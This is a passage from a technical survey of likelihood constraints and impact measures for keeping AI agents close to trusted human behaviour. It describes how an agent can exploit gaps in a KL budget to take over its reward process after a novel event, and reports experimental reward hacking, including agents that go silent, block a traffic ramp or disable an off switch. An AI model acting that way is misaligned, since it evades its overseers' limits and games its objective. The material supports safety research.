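A related problem is that a model in public use receives far more requests than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values, assuming that the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The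 negative logarithm (base 10) falls from 6 to 5, so under the power law each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by about 0.83. For the worst request in 100,000, it would be about 3.5, a probability of about 0.0003.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk of the single worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. That is a reasonable starting point for a chatbot with a stable group of users, but an agent that pursues a goal may create situations unlike any in the test requests.

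### When the reference is a copy

A KL penalty or a cap on the likelihood ratio requires the reference distribution's probability for each action. Designers can't look up that probability for a human operator, so they train a model to imitate the operators and use it as the reference distribution β. People trust the operators' own distribution, which we can call τ. The designers want the agent's distribution π to be close to τ, but they can only enforce closeness to β.

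For ordinary distances, two short steps can't add up to a long one, a property known as the triangle inequality. KL divergence lacks it, as Cohen and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitator's coin and the agent's coin both land heads with probability 0.005. Then

KL(π||β) = 0

KL(τ||β) = −ln 0.995 = 0.005 nats

KL(π||τ) = infinite

The agent matches the imitator exactly, and the imitator is very close to the trusted source, but the agent does something the trusted source never does. The same example works for any positive threshold if the probability of heads is small enough.

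Training tends to leave an imitator with a little probability on actions the operators never take. An imitator usually learns by giving high probability to the actions in the operators' records, which means minimising the average of −ln β(a) over those actions. That average equals the entropy of the operators' behaviour plus KL(τ||β). Training therefore reduces KL(τ||β), which barely penalises small probabilities on actions the operators never take. Designers can't infer the size of the error from the training loss, because they don't know how much of the loss comes from the operators' own variability.

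Two limits from earlier sections show how much risk imitation error can add. If the operators never cause a catastrophe and KL(τ||β) is 0.01 nats over a whole run, the imitator may cause one with probability up to 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. An agent with a KL budget of 1 nat relative to that imitator could then cause one with probability up to about 36%. If 0.01 nats were instead the average per token, the divergence over a 500-token answer would be 5 nats, and the imitator's own risk could be as high as 99.3%.

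With some other divergences, the two limits do combine into a bound on the agent risk. Total variation distances add, so if the agent is within δ₁ of the imitator and the imitator is within δ₂ of the operators, the agent risk is at most p₀ + δ₁ + δ₂. Likelihood ratios multiply, so if the agent never takes an action more than r times as often as the imitator does, and the imitator never takes one more than s times as often as the operators do, the agent risk is at most r × s × p₀. But ordinary imitation learning doesn't guarantee that s is finite. In the coin example it is infinite, because the operators' probability of heads is zero and the imitator's is not.

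### After an unprecedented event

The main theorem in the paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that the gap can remain large in new situations even for an idealised imitator, although better imitation should shrink it. This imitator takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computable model of how the trusted people might behave. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program, so simple models start with more weight. The imitator then raises the weights of models that predicted the people's actions well. This procedure is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

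The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. For every model of the people, there is a second model that makes identical predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts that they will pursue the agent's objective almost perfectly. The second program needs to be only Δ bits longer, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The first two terms are the description lengths of the objective U and the event E. The third is the description length of the product of v, the score the policy has to exceed, and ξ, the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The program uses this product to determine when to stop searching for a better policy. The constant d covers the remaining code, such as the search.

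Because the two models agree on everything before E, no amount of past data can favour one over the other. After E, models of the second kind therefore still have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability it has under the near-optimal policy, so

KL(near-optimal policy || imitator) ≤ Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats

The preprint states the limit with Δ divided by log 2, but its proof gives Δ bits, which is Δ times log 2 in nats. If Δ were 20, a budget of 13.9 nats would let the agent follow the near-optimal policy from the moment E happens, even if the people would never behave that way.

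A cap on the likelihood ratio doesn't solve this problem. The proof shows that the ratio is at most 2^Δ for every sequence of actions, or about a million when Δ is 20. Therefore, if the near-optimal policy is certain to cause a catastrophe, the imitator's base risk after E is at least 2^(−Δ), even though the people's own risk may be zero.

The agent can wait for a suitable event, and if it copies the imitator until then, it uses none of its KL budget. The event can be as simple as the calendar reaching a certain date, and new dates keep arriving. More training data rules out events that have already happened, so the simplest event still to come becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In practice, the KL budget that designers could safely allow would hardly increase with more data.

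The danger depends on whether near-optimal behaviour is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the process that sets its reward, and that is clever enough to recognise this. If harmless policies earn as much reward, the theorem still holds but is much less worrying.

The size of Δ also matters. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but code for a search and a Bayesian update could easily take several hundred bits. At 500 bits, the theorem would guarantee only that a near-optimal policy exists within 347 nats of the imitator, while their experiments allowed just 10 or 20 nats. But long-lived agents can have much larger budgets. An allowance of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10,000 nats over ten million tokens, which would cover a program of about 14,000 bits.

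### The Mixtral experiment

A trained language model is not a Solomonoff inductor, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit a real imitator in a similar way. In this experiment, described earlier, agents rewarded for a student's positive replies learned to say nothing. The reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

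The KL budget rose gradually during training from zero to 10 or 20 nats per episode. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

The first few empty replies used a lot of the agents' budget, because Mixtral seldom predicts that a teacher will say nothing. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The 20-nat agent also used some of its budget to switch once from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode.

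GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent named first won, with 95% margins.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

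Cohen and colleagues use the 10-nat result to argue that the agent is further from real human conversation than from Mixtral. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, an agent that is always silent can be within 10 nats of the source of the training data only if at least one conversation in 22,026 from that source has a silent teacher. They think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,026 would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you," so they conclude that the agent's divergence from the source probably exceeds 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral does not.

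This is a judgement about the data rather than a measurement, and the figure of 22,026 applies only to behaviour that the agent always shows. The 10-nat agent couldn't reliably produce silence. If half its episodes contained repeated silence, the same conclusion would require such conversations to be rarer than one in two billion. Mixtral's training text may also contain broken transcripts with many blank turns, in which case the model was imitating its data accurately. Designers would then have a different problem, because the data would not be a trustworthy reference.

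The agents were then trained on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, so the average divergence per token fell.

The 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A longer episode gives the agent more time to benefit from a switch after it has used the divergence needed to make it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

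The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a modest budget to push a real imitator into a simple pattern that the imitator then continues. But silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward, so the experiment doesn't show that near-optimal policies are generally simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

When Cohen and colleagues shared the paper on LessWrong, one reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would also have to look normal. This adds nothing if the reference summaries are made from the same imitator's output, because the summaries can't diverge more than the full texts do (the data-processing inequality). It could help if the reference summaries came from real human conversations, where a silent teacher might be much rarer than in the imitator's output.

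### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022. The imitator ranks the models of the trusted people by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

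Suppose three models remain, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and action c is catastrophic.

| | Action a | Action b | Action c | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | – |
| Bayesian average | 0.978 | 0.0125 | 0.0095 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |

If model 1 is correct, the people never take c, but the Bayesian average takes it almost 1% of the time. An agent with a ratio cap of 10 could take it up to 9.5% of the time. If the limit is instead set relative to the pessimistic imitator, the agent can't take c at all under any finite cap or KL budget.

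The guarantee returns because the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the correct model does, as long as the correct model is among those it keeps. A smaller reference probability can only increase the agent's measured divergence, so

KL(π||pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π||τ)

Any agent within the budget relative to the imitator is therefore also within it relative to the trusted people. The same holds for a cap on the likelihood ratio, so p₁ ≤ r × p₀ applies with the trusted people's base risk as p₀. Models that switch to pursuing the objective after an unprecedented event can't undermine this, because they can lower the minimum but not raise it.

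If α is below δ times the correct model's initial weight, the imitator always keeps that model with probability at least 1 − δ. If that weight is one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. A program that models human behaviour would probably be very long, so its initial weight would be far smaller. The imitator would then have to keep a huge number of models, which would lead to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

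Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over infinite time, is finite. Requests must therefore become rare eventually, but they may do so slowly. For example, the sum is finite if the probability at step t is t^(−0.34), which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million steps and a 0.9% chance of asking at the millionth.

The agent must also be free not to act. If the models disagree about everything, every minimum is zero and any action has an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for help in this case too, which requires people to be available whenever it is running.

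The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Developers could train several networks and take the minimum of their probabilities, much as consensus sampling combines several models. But networks with similar architectures and data may all make the same mistake, and the minimum protects against an error only if at least one network avoids it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

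Cohen and colleagues published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also relies on a trusted human but changes the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long period of high rewards, the agent avoids new schemes that could plausibly lead to −L. A mentor takes over whenever the reward the agent predicts falls below a threshold.

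Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event with a short description before a mentor has done so. Their result covers the simple unprecedented events used in the earlier theorem, and it does not require a limit on the agent's divergence from an imitator. It offers less protection against a disaster that takes a long program to describe, or one that a mentor has already caused on a smaller scale.

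### Where a trusted reference comes from

Even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating randomly sampled humans as one option. Such people are unlikely to cause accidents that take unusual skill or effort, but some may commit fraud or sabotage. Designers can select operators with good records, but 1,000 clean runs from each of 30 operators are not enough evidence that the base risk is below one in 10,000.

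Developers of language models usually start instead from a model trained on a vast collection of text by unvetted authors. Safety training improves the model, but results from Angell and colleagues show that it can still have a base risk of roughly one in 10,000 or more on many harmful requests. With p₀ at one in 10,000, a KL budget of 1 nat would allow a harmful answer up to 15.5% of the time, and a ratio cap of 10 would allow one up to 0.1% of the time.

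For some tasks, designers can avoid using an imitator. If ten operators each propose a plan independently and the agent only chooses among the ten, best-of-n sampling guarantees a likelihood ratio of at most 10 relative to the operators. Nobody has to compute a probability or train an imitator. This takes ten times the labour, and the agent can never do better than the best human plan it receives. The designers still need to know the operators' base risk. To show that the agent's risk is below one in 10,000, they would need 300,000 clean runs by the operators.

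## Comparison with impact measures

Unlike a likelihood constraint, which depends on how an agent acts, an impact measure depends on what happens afterwards, usually compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The two are most alike when the impact measure is a divergence between outcome distributions and uses the reference's behaviour as its baseline.

### From close actions to low impact

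Suppose designers define an agent's impact as KL(outcomes), the divergence of its outcome distribution from the reference's under some description of what happens in the world. By the data-processing inequality, an agent within a budget of D nats has an impact of at most D, for any description and any environment. In the running example, the impact is 0.0028 nats if the description records only whether the catastrophe happened, and at most 0.1445 nats under any other description.

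Limiting impact directly allows more behaviour but requires more knowledge. To calculate 0.0028, designers have to know that action b leads to the catastrophe 2% of the time. They also have to choose a description of the world, and a limit under one description may allow large changes under another. For example, an agent could double a city's electricity use without changing the probability of the catastrophe.

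### A harmless file name that costs 20.7 nats

The implication doesn't hold in reverse, because an agent can have low impact and still diverge greatly from the operators. Suppose the operators save each report under a random nine-digit name, and the agent always uses 123456789. The operators pick that name with probability 10⁻⁹, so the agent's divergence from them is ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats. If nobody ever uses the names for anything, the agent has changed nothing that matters, and its impact is zero under every description that leaves out the name.

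A budget that permits this file name would also let an agent guarantee a catastrophe that the operators cause once in a billion runs. Smaller habits add up too. If the operators use a certain date format one time in ten, choosing independently each time, an agent that always uses it adds 2.3 nats per date, so nine dates use as much of the budget as the file name.

A KL penalty has the same effect. The best-scoring policy under a penalty of strength λ weights each output by its reference probability, so the harmless file name needs a reward advantage of about 20.7λ before the agent uses it half the time. A catastrophic action that the operators take once in a billion times needs the same advantage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning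 from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it also limits how much a policy can learn. Likelihood constraints thus restrict harmless new actions and rare benefits for the same reason.

### Which actions are interchangeable

Designers can allow some harmless novelty by grouping actions that they know to be equally dangerous and measuring the divergence between the groups. The chain rule splits the divergence into two parts:

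KL(actions) = KL(groups) + average KL(actions within a group)

If all the file names form one group, the first part is zero and the second is 20.7 nats. When every action in a group leads to an event with the same probability, the choice within the group can't affect the event. The agent risk then satisfies

kl(p₁, p₀) ≤ KL(groups)

The designers need to know only that the members of a group are equally dangerous, not how dangerous they are. This takes much less knowledge than a full model of the environment, but a mistake can remove the protection entirely. Suppose the server runs a script every night, and saving a report under the script's name wipes the backups. The operators do this by accident once in a billion saves. If the grouping ignores file names, the agent could do it every time and the divergence measured over groups would still be zero.

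If the probabilities within each group differ by at most ε, the agent risk is at most the limit calculated from KL(groups), plus ε. To keep the risk below one in a million, designers therefore have to be sure that no two of the billion names differ in risk by that much. For file names, engineers can ensure this by having a separate program choose the name, so that the agent's choice has no effect (a contraction coefficient of zero). They can't do the same for a business plan or software, because the content is the reason for using the agent. Someone has to understand what an unusual plan would do before grouping it with ordinary ones.

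Grouping also leaves some events outside the guarantee. If an auditor later searches for reports by name, the agent's naming habit affects whether the auditor finds them, so a limit that ignores names doesn't apply to that event.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of low impact that would make even a badly chosen goal safe. Their AI maximises

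U = u − μR

where u is its goal, R is a penalty for its impact and μ sets the penalty's weight. They keep u bounded so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge gain. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Every action changes the position of some atoms, and chaotic processes can amplify the change. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then decides a close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have foreseen which candidate would benefit. Their impact measure therefore compares probabilities estimated in advance, as a divergence does, and the breakfast counts as low impact.

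Several of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals for R are distances between outcome distributions. One sorts possible worlds into cells according to millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change in the probability of any one cell. When there are many cells, this R can be tiny even if the AI completely changes which outcomes are possible. Suppose the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million cells without the AI, and in any of a million other cells with it. The largest change is only 0.000001, although the two distributions don't overlap. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes over all cells, would be 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example and mention that softer versions could work.

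Another proposal, from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to take a large set of utility functions and check how much each one's expected value depends on whether the AI is on. If the set contained every utility function with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference in expected value would equal the total variation distance between the distributions over worlds with the AI on and with it off. They also make the comparison conditional on other facts about the world. This is stricter, because an AI that changes little on average may change a lot in some rare situation.

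"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes a measure of impact, undetectability, that is close to KL divergence and related divergences. An ideal observer receives randomly chosen pieces of information about the future and tries to tell whether the AI was ever on. The more information the observer needs before one answer is on average ten times as likely as the other, the lower the impact. If the average is over futures in which the AI was on, this threshold corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the baseline is a trusted reference, limiting the chi-squared divergence of the agent's actions from that reference to less than 9 would keep the observer below the threshold, however much of the future they examined.

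A likelihood constraint misses harm that doesn't come through the agent's official actions, such as harm from its response times or from people who exploit its published policy. An impact measure that compares a world with the AI to one without it includes this harm. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on, which leaves its decisions as the only visible difference between the two worlds.

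The disadvantage of this impact measure is that it requires predicting both worlds. The AI makes its own best estimate of R, so the method's safety depends on the AI's model of the world. With a likelihood constraint, a mistaken model can make the agent less useful, but the limit on its risk remains valid.

### Relative reachability

Other impact measures score how much an agent has changed what is still possible, rather than comparing probability distributions. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) fits most of these proposals into one structure, with a baseline and a measure of deviation from it.

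Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its task reward minus a penalty for the deviation. Their own measure is relative reachability:

deviation = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach x.

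Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, so there are eight possible states. From the state in which all three are intact, an agent can reach all eight. After breaking one vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 4/8. After breaking all three, it can reach only one, so the deviation is 7/8. An earlier measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

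The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in small grid worlds, with 20 runs each. In one, set in a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. Preventing changes that the agent did not cause is called interference.

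Using inaction as the baseline caused a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The agent's task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, and the vase would break if the agent did nothing. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to return the world to the baseline. They avoided offsetting with stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only.

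Human operators would seldom take a customer's dish or destroy a vase they had just rescued. An agent whose action distribution is close to theirs would seldom do so either, and designers would not have to find the right baseline first. However, the operators might break vases out of carelessness, and a likelihood constraint gives the agent no reason to be more careful than they are.

### Attainable utility preservation

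Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a broader measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent pays a penalty when an action changes how much of each it could collect from then on. In the version that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe, the penalty for action a is

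sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most auxiliary reward i that the agent could obtain after the action. The designers usually divide this by the sum of the values after doing nothing. Suppose an action lowers the first value from 10 to 6 and raises the second from 5 to 8. The penalty is (4 + 3)/15, or about 0.47.

The penalty covers gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses, because an agent that can suddenly achieve much more has acquired power. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in an environment where the agent could disable its off switch to reach its goal. With inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. But penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want.

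*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards led to cautious and effective behaviour, so the auxiliary rewards need not resemble the true objective. This is probably because actions with large effects tend to change the agent's prospects for many goals at once. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, treats relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of a general measure that compares the value of the current state with that of the baseline from many points of view.

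Both measures require far more knowledge of the environment than a likelihood constraint does. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to predict the results of doing nothing and computed reachability between every pair of states, which is impossible outside small environments. They also tuned each penalty's weight on the agent's true performance, which designers of a real system would not know. Overman and Bayati list similar problems with attainable utility preservation, which requires an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, has no principled rule for setting the weight, and gives no formal guarantee on how often things go wrong.

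Their own method replaces the value functions with scores from any overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts the weight as the agent works:

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

The agent becomes more cautious after each failure. Overman and Bayati report that failure rates closely matched the targets in tests with a coding agent and in text-based games. The method suits frequent, tolerable failures, but it can't provide the same assurance for a catastrophe that must never happen, because it responds to losses after they occur.

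### What total variation implies for an impact score

A likelihood constraint also limits impact scores that are not divergences, because the earlier limits on harm scores apply to any score between 0 and 1. Under total variation, the agent's average score differs from the reference's by at most TV(actions). Relative reachability is one such score. The limit holds whether its baseline is the starting state, inaction or stepwise inaction, because in each case the score depends on what happened during the run, not on who was acting. For a run with many steps, TV(actions) is the distance between the agent's and the reference's distributions over whole trajectories.

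Suppose the operators break one of the three vases in one run out of a hundred, so their average score is 0.005. The agent in the running example has a total variation distance of 0.09 from them, which limits its average score to 0.095. Its KL divergence of 0.1445 nats limits the average to 0.078, and its likelihood ratio cap of 10 limits it to 0.05. The cap's limit holds even for scores with no maximum, such as the scaled attainable utility penalty, because the theorem on quantilizers and costs requires only nonnegative scores.

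A low impact score doesn't imply a small divergence, as the file name example shows, and it doesn't rule out harm. In its simplest form, relative reachability doesn't penalize changes that can be undone, so an agent could move a customer's money to the wrong account and still have an impact score of zero if it could move the money back.

### Inaction or trusted behaviour as the baseline

An agent that always does nothing can't serve as the reference for a useful likelihood constraint. The KL divergence would be infinite for any agent that ever acted, and a total variation limit of 0.09 would let the agent act at most 9% of the time. Impact measures can use inaction as the reference because they compare states of the world, and many actions leave the world almost as it was.

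Inaction isn't always a safe baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it isn't penalized relative to stepwise inaction for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but point out that this is hard to define for tasks in general. A reference distribution learned from human drivers is such a baseline, without anyone having to define what following the road means.

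The reference may itself have a large impact. Suppose the operators run a logging company and score 0.6 on some impact measure with a maximum of 1. An agent within a total variation distance of 0.09 scores between 0.51 and 0.69. The constraint prevents the agent from being much more or much less destructive than the operators. An impact measure with inaction as the baseline would give the agent a reason to fell fewer trees than the operators.

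*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a comparable result for language models whose answers are graded by an imperfect program. In one setting, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that exploited the program's errors. A strong penalty cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the original model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty.

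A divergence also doesn't depend on how severe a harm is. Raising the probability of a broken vase from 0.0002 to 0.002 gives an outcome divergence of 0.0028 nats, and so does the same change in the probability of a flood that kills thousands. Designers can set the budget for the worst event they want to prevent, but the same budget then applies to broken vases.

Impact measures distinguish between large and small changes, but a large change isn't always a serious harm. If one of the three vases in the room were a person, killing that person would halve the number of reachable states, just as breaking a vase does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The measure would then depend on people's values, which a general impact measure was supposed to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues also note that quantilizers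 help prevent side effects but provide no way to measure them.

### A guarantee based on occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a method that lies between the two approaches. It penalises divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and the reference's, which describe where each policy spends its time. The method therefore compares outcomes, but its baseline is trusted behaviour instead of inaction.

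Their Theorem 5.1, from the 2025 version of the paper, concerns a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r on the reference's behaviour. If the agent visits only states and actions that the reference also visits,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the reference, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures.

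The proof uses the chi-squared formula for harm scores from an earlier section. If both rewards are shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference, then "proxy − r × true" has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference. By the formula, its average under the agent is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, the term after the minus sign is 0.3. An agent that has raised the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations must then have raised the true reward by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If it has raised the proxy by only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.125.

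The largest proxy gain possible within this divergence is √0.25, or 0.5. The guarantee is positive only if the agent achieves more than √(1 − r²) of that gain, a threshold that is 60% here and would be 87% if the correlation r were 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments the guarantee can never be positive, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. With a reliable estimate of r, designers can check after training whether the agent has passed the threshold, but r depends on the true reward, which they can't observe directly.

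The theorem limits an average, so it gives weak protection against rare catastrophes. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it ignores one catastrophic state. That state lowers the true reward by 100 standard deviations, and the reference spends a millionth of its time there. If the catastrophe is otherwise unrelated to the proxy, the correlation is still about 0.995. With a chi-squared divergence of about 1 and a proxy gain of 0.3, the theorem guarantees an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. Yet the agent could spend almost a thousand times as much time in the catastrophic state as the reference does. This would reduce the average true reward by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than the proxy gain, so the true reward would still rise.

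### Estimating occupancy divergence

A policy alone doesn't determine its occupancy measure, which also depends on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore run both policies in a simulator and train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm uses this output to compute a penalty, subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward, updates the agent and repeats the process.

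The method therefore requires a simulator, or enough safe experience in the real world, but not an explicit model of every consequence. It also depends on the discriminator's accuracy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, relies on the same kind of estimate.

Laidlaw and colleagues make training stable with two adjustments that would be a concern for rare catastrophes. They cap the size of the discriminator's contribution to the reward, and they leave out the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the chi-squared divergence. A catastrophic action that the reference almost never takes would produce one of the highest values, so the estimate might omit it if the agent took it less than 1% of the time.

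### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on actions and on occupancy measures, each with KL and chi-squared divergence. In all five environments, an agent that maximised the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy.

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway and its on-ramp. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward was a short commute. Without a penalty, the agent stopped a car permanently on the ramp, which let motorway traffic flow freely but trapped everyone behind that car. In the pandemic simulation, the agent set the level of restrictions, and the proxy left out the political damage they caused. The glucose agent gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. The chat agent was a language model with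 1.4 billion parameters, its proxy was a small reward model, and a much larger reward model represented the true reward. In the tomato grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant appear watered.

The references imitated sources that people might trust, including a standard model of human driving, real and hand-written pandemic policies, and a conventional insulin controller. The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

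| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
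| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest in glucose control. Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties on actions with 21 combinations of divergence and weight, and none had a better median than the reference. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the agent achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. An agent can stay close to the reference at each step by giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose then drifts far outside the healthy range, and the occupancy penalty responds to that drift.

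The experiments covered a wide range of weights, so the penalties on actions probably didn't fail just because they were too weak or too strong. More likely, they failed because they penalize a change in dose by the same amount whether it helps or harms the patient, which is the problem of harmless novelty again.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In the traffic simulation, the KL penalty on actions achieved 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 84% for the best occupancy penalty. In the pandemic simulation, even the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy achieved only 11%. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties that compared only states. These did best in the pandemic simulation, but in the traffic simulation the chi-squared version scored −2.18, worse than both penalties on actions.

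The chi-squared penalty usually did better than the KL penalty, and in chat it was also easier to tune. It improved on the reference at five weights spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two, about a factor of three apart. At the best KL weight, one of the five chat models still exploited the proxy, and a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its answers to the reference's only 12% of the time. The lowest rate for chi-squared was 52%.

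Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights using the true reward, which is unavailable when a proxy is necessary. For glucose control with the chi-squared occupancy penalty, three of the seven weights did better than the reference. A weight five times higher than the best one gave −113.3, much worse than the reference. In theory, a stronger penalty should bring the agent closer to the reference, so errors in the discriminator or in training probably caused this result.

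### Why the two penalties coincide in single-turn chat

The table has no occupancy figures for chat because the two penalties are identical there. In a single-turn conversation, the state is a prompt from a fixed set and the action is the model's whole response, so the occupancy measure is the distribution over prompt-response pairs. The probability of the prompt cancels from the likelihood ratio, so the divergence between occupancy measures equals the divergence between response distributions, averaged over prompts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes the same observation about the KL penalty.

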